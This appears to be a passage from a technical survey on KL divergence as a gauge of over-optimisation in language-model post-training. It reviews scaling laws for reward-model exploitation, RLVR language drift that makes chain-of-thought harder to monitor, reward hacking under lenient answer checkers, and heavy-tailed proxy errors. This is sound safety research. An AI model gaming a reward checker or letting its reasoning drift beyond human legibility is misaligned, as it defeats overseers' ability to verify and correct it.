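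σ √(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}).

The second limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is on average at most √(2 ln m) standard deviations above the mean, so even perfect knowledge of those responses gives a limited gain. Aouad and colleagues construct cases that come within a constant factor of the bound, so performance scales as √min(log M, K).

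The law suggests a KL budget of about ln(pM). With p = 1, the limit from the data is 7.1 nats for 600 comparisons and 13.3 for 300,000, so 500 times as much data less than doubles the divergence it can support. Beyond that point the model predicts a plateau. The proxy in the proof makes the best possible use of the comparisons, but a trained reward model can make systematic mistakes that turn the plateau into a decline.

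A 70-billion-parameter reward model supplied the gold labels, and the proxies had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. The researchers varied M from 600 to 300,000 and recorded the highest gold reward that each proxy achieved on 128 new prompts. They used best-of-n with up to 8,192 responses, and an exponential reweighting of the same responses as an idealised form of reinforcement learning. Curves of the form a + b√(ln M), fitted to these maxima, had R² values between 0.947 and 0.992, where 1 is a perfect fit.

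The fit is good but tests only the law's dependence on M, and a plain ln M fitted almost as well (0.990 against 0.992 for the smallest proxy and best-of-n). The number of training prompts also rose with the number of comparisons, from 2 to 1,000, so some of the benefit may come from more varied prompts. The largest sample, 8,192 responses, corresponds to a KL divergence of only 8 nats, far less than a long reinforcement learning run can reach.

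### Language drift when a program checks the answers

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a program checks the model's final answer, and the reward ignores the wording of the reasoning that comes before it, called the chain of thought. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (Sullivan and Koller, October 2026) examines how far that wording can move from ordinary language. It defines language drift as KL(human language‖π), which compares the model with human language instead of the reference policy and reverses the usual direction of the divergence.

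They prove that supervised fine-tuning on a fixed set of examples limits this drift, but RLVR does not. They also prove that any cap on language drift lowers the highest reward a model can reach, and conclude that keeping reasoning readable may require accepting lower performance.

The second theorem doesn't establish how steep the trade-off is, and it could be negligible. If people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model explains each answer just as a person would but is right 99.99% of the time, its language drift is only 0.6 nats. The drift becomes infinite only as the model's error rate goes to zero. The definition also counts lost variety as drift, so a model that always gave the same clear explanation would have very high drift.

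Sullivan and Koller trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They couldn't measure the divergence from human language, so they tested legibility. They gave three other models part of the reasoning, without the question, and had them predict the answer it led to. For Llama and Gemma, reasoning was less legible after RLVR than after supervised fine-tuning, but for Qwen there was almost no difference.

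Before training, Qwen gave a correct answer somewhere in its output on about 61% of problems, compared with 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma. Sullivan and Koller infer that language drifts when a model has to discover new behaviour. That fits the results, but the evidence is limited to three small models and one dataset. Llama and Gemma runs with different random seeds were also harder for each other to follow, which suggests that each run drifted in a different direction.

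Accuracy rose in all three models, so this kind of drift isn't over-optimisation against the reward. It does make the reasoning harder for people to read and monitor, which the reward didn't cover. A large KL can therefore accompany a real gain on the task even when the model has become worse in other ways.

### Equal KL, different outcomes

KL divergence does not show which responses gained probability. Suppose the reference policy gives answers A and B equally often. A is correct and B is wrong, but the program that checks answers accepts both. A policy that gives A 90% of the time and one that gives B 90% of the time both have a divergence of 0.37 nats and earn the same proxy reward, so neither number distinguishes the good policy from the bad one.

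Li, Pandey and Chen (2026) apply this to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the intended task, in *Wrong the Same Way*. The best policy under a KL penalty multiplies every accepted response's probability by the same factor. If a fifth of the reference policy's accepted responses are wrong, a fifth of the best policy's will be too. Weakening the penalty raises the KL divergence but doesn't change that share.

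Practical training departs from this ideal in both directions, because an update for one prompt also changes the model's answers to others. Li and colleagues trained a tiny model on 64 multiplication problems with a checker that also accepted one particular wrong answer to each. When every problem had a different accepted wrong answer, the wrong share of accepted responses fell from about 13% to 2.5%. When all 64 problems had the same one, the share averaged 16%, though one bad run accounted for much of that. At three times the learning rate, it rose in all ten runs, by an average of 60 percentage points. The result depended on how often the model repeated the same mistake on prompts where the checker accepted it, which KL doesn't measure.

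A defender of KL could argue that these comparisons mix different kinds of training. Gao and colleagues found smooth curves for a fixed method, reward model and set of prompts. A developer who has measured one such curve can use it to judge similar runs.

### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Whether a small KL limits exploitation of the proxy reward depends on how extreme the proxy's errors can be. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, a policy can achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy reward at any KL above zero.

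For example, suppose the chance that a reference response has a proxy reward above t is 1/t². Rewards above a million then occur once in 10¹² responses. A policy that produces them once in 100,000 responses, and otherwise matches the reference, raises the average proxy reward by at least 10. Its KL divergence from the reference is about 0.00015 nats. Ordinary quality hardly changes because almost all responses are the same as before.

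With light tails, the same gain requires a substantial KL divergence. If rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, raising the mean by 10 requires at least 7.6 nats. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of true quality, and quality has no upper limit, weakening the penalty can raise true quality without limit.

The reward models they tested look light-tailed. Scores from Starling 7B, an open reward model, were roughly normally distributed on 16,000 responses written by a Llama model, although the results on random strings of tokens were ambiguous. They also searched for strings that received too high a score from Starling. The best one they found was so improbable that using it in 1% of responses would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02.

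The theorem describes a possible failure that nobody has yet found in a language reward model. Training might not find policies that fail this way, even where they exist. A bounded reward, such as pass or fail, rules them out, because the average of a reward between 0 and 1 can rise by at most √(KL/2). The safe result, however, requires errors to be independent of quality, and Kwa and colleagues think real errors probably aren't.

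### Whole trajectories and the χ² divergence

When a model acts over many steps, small changes to each action can add up to a very different outcome. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) therefore proposes comparing occupancy measures, which describe how often a policy reaches each situation and what it does there. In the paper's simulation of diabetes care, a policy that gave slightly less insulin at each step stayed close to the original in its actions, but the patient's glucose left the healthy range.

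They also replace KL with the χ² divergence, which is the average of π/π_ref over π's responses, minus 1. The table shows the true reward after training on a flawed proxy, with each method at its best penalty strength. Higher is better, and the units differ between rows.

| Task | Original policy | No penalty | KL over actions | KL over occupancy | χ² over occupancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
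| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Chat responses | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

Using occupancy made a large difference in glucose control and a small one in traffic. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the penalty strengths using the true reward, which a developer wouldn't know. For a single chat response the two kinds of comparison are the same, so the last row compares only χ² with KL, and the difference between them is smaller than the variation between KL runs.

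One problem with action-level penalties is that they average over steps, which can make a large total drift look small. For long agent runs, it is therefore safer to report the sum over steps. *Sparse but Critical* proves a related bound: if two policies differ only at certain steps, and by at most ε nats at each, their sequence KL is at most ε times the average number of those steps.

The χ² divergence is far more sensitive to responses that the reference policy almost never gives. In the heavy-tailed example it is about 100, although the KL is only 0.00015 nats. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove a guarantee that KL lacks. If r is the correlation between proxy and true reward under the reference policy, then, with each gain measured in standard deviations of its own reward,

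true gain ≥ (1/r)[proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.9, χ² is 1 and the proxy reward rises by one standard deviation, the true reward must rise by at least 0.63 standard deviations. This bound is closer to a real test for over-optimisation than any KL threshold. But estimating the correlation requires gold labels, and χ² is even harder to estimate than KL because of rare responses with enormous probability ratios.

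### Training without a penalty

*DAPO* (2025), a widely used recipe for training reasoning models, omits the KL penalty on the grounds that such models have to move far from their initial policy. It also computes rewards by checking final answers, so there is no learned reward model to exploit. A large divergence is poor evidence of over-optimisation if useful training routinely produces one.

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a different reason for the penalty. Under a pass/fail reward, every policy that gives only passing answers earns the same reward, and the penalty selects one of them, the reference policy with failing answers removed. Its KL divergence from the reference policy is −ln(pass rate), or 1.6 nats if the reference policy passes 20% of the time. A policy that always passes but has a divergence of 50 nats has moved about 48 nats further than the reward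 required. The extra divergence could come from harmless changes of style, unreadable reasoning or a collapse in entropy.

Experiments with penalties give mixed results:

- *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a coefficient of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it.
- In *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025), an 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached the same training reward on mathematics problems at a lower KL when the penalty was stronger.
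- *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) found that a reverse-KL penalty kept strict reward hacking at or below 0.7%, compared with 42–55% without it. One prompt was an exception, with up to 7.6%. Larger penalties mainly reduced accuracy.

These results don't contradict Gao and colleagues, who compared gold reward at equal KL. A penalty can prevent hacking simply by keeping the policy closer to the reference, as stopping early would.

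### The cost of a misread KL

Suppose a developer knows from earlier runs the KL at which gold reward peaks, and stops training when the estimated KL reaches that value. In Gao and colleagues' reinforcement learning formula, for example, α/β = 3 puts the peak at e⁴, or 54.6 nats. If the estimate is wrong, training stops at a different true KL. Let c be the square root of the ratio of that KL to the KL at the peak. The formula then gives a gold reward of c(1 − ln c) times its peak value, whatever the ratio α/β. The last column uses the quadratic form d(α − βd) with the same peak, which gives c(2 − c) times the peak value.

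| Gauge reading | True KL when training stops, nats | Share of peak gain, reinforcement learning formula | Share of peak gain, quadratic formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five times too high | 10.9 | 81% | 69% |
| Twice too high | 27.3 | 95% | 91% |
| Correct | 54.6 | 100% | 100% |
| Half the true value | 109 | 92% | 83% |
| A fifth of the true value | 273 | 44% | −53% |

Under the first formula, stopping training by a KL estimate that is half the true value loses about 8% of the peak gain, and stopping by one that is five times too high loses about 19%. The nearest-neighbour estimator made errors of these sizes for Gaussian clouds in 1,024 dimensions that had shifted or narrowed. Moderate errors lose little of the gain because the curve is flat near its peak. Large underestimates are much worse than equally large overestimates because they let training continue into the decline. For a cloud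 that had widened, the same estimator gave a negative value, and training would never stop if the estimate never reached the stopping threshold of 54.6.

A constant bias would not matter if the developer had located the peak with the same estimator, because the estimate at the peak would be wrong by the same factor. This does not hold when the new run drifts in a different way from the old ones.

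Even if KL is measured exactly, training has to stop at the right value, and that value is sensitive to the fitted constants. If α/β were 2.5 instead of 3, the peak would be at 20 nats, and stopping at 54.6 would lose 18% of the gain, about the same loss as overestimating KL by a factor of five would cause. Collecting new human comparisons during training moves the peak to a higher KL. Under simplifying assumptions, Gao and colleagues' formula implies that splitting training into two rounds, each with a new reward model, multiplies the KL at the peak by four, to 218 nats.

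Finding the target KL requires gold labels from this run or a similar one. A developer who collects them at several checkpoints can see directly whether gold reward is still rising. KL is then mainly useful for deciding when to collect more labels.
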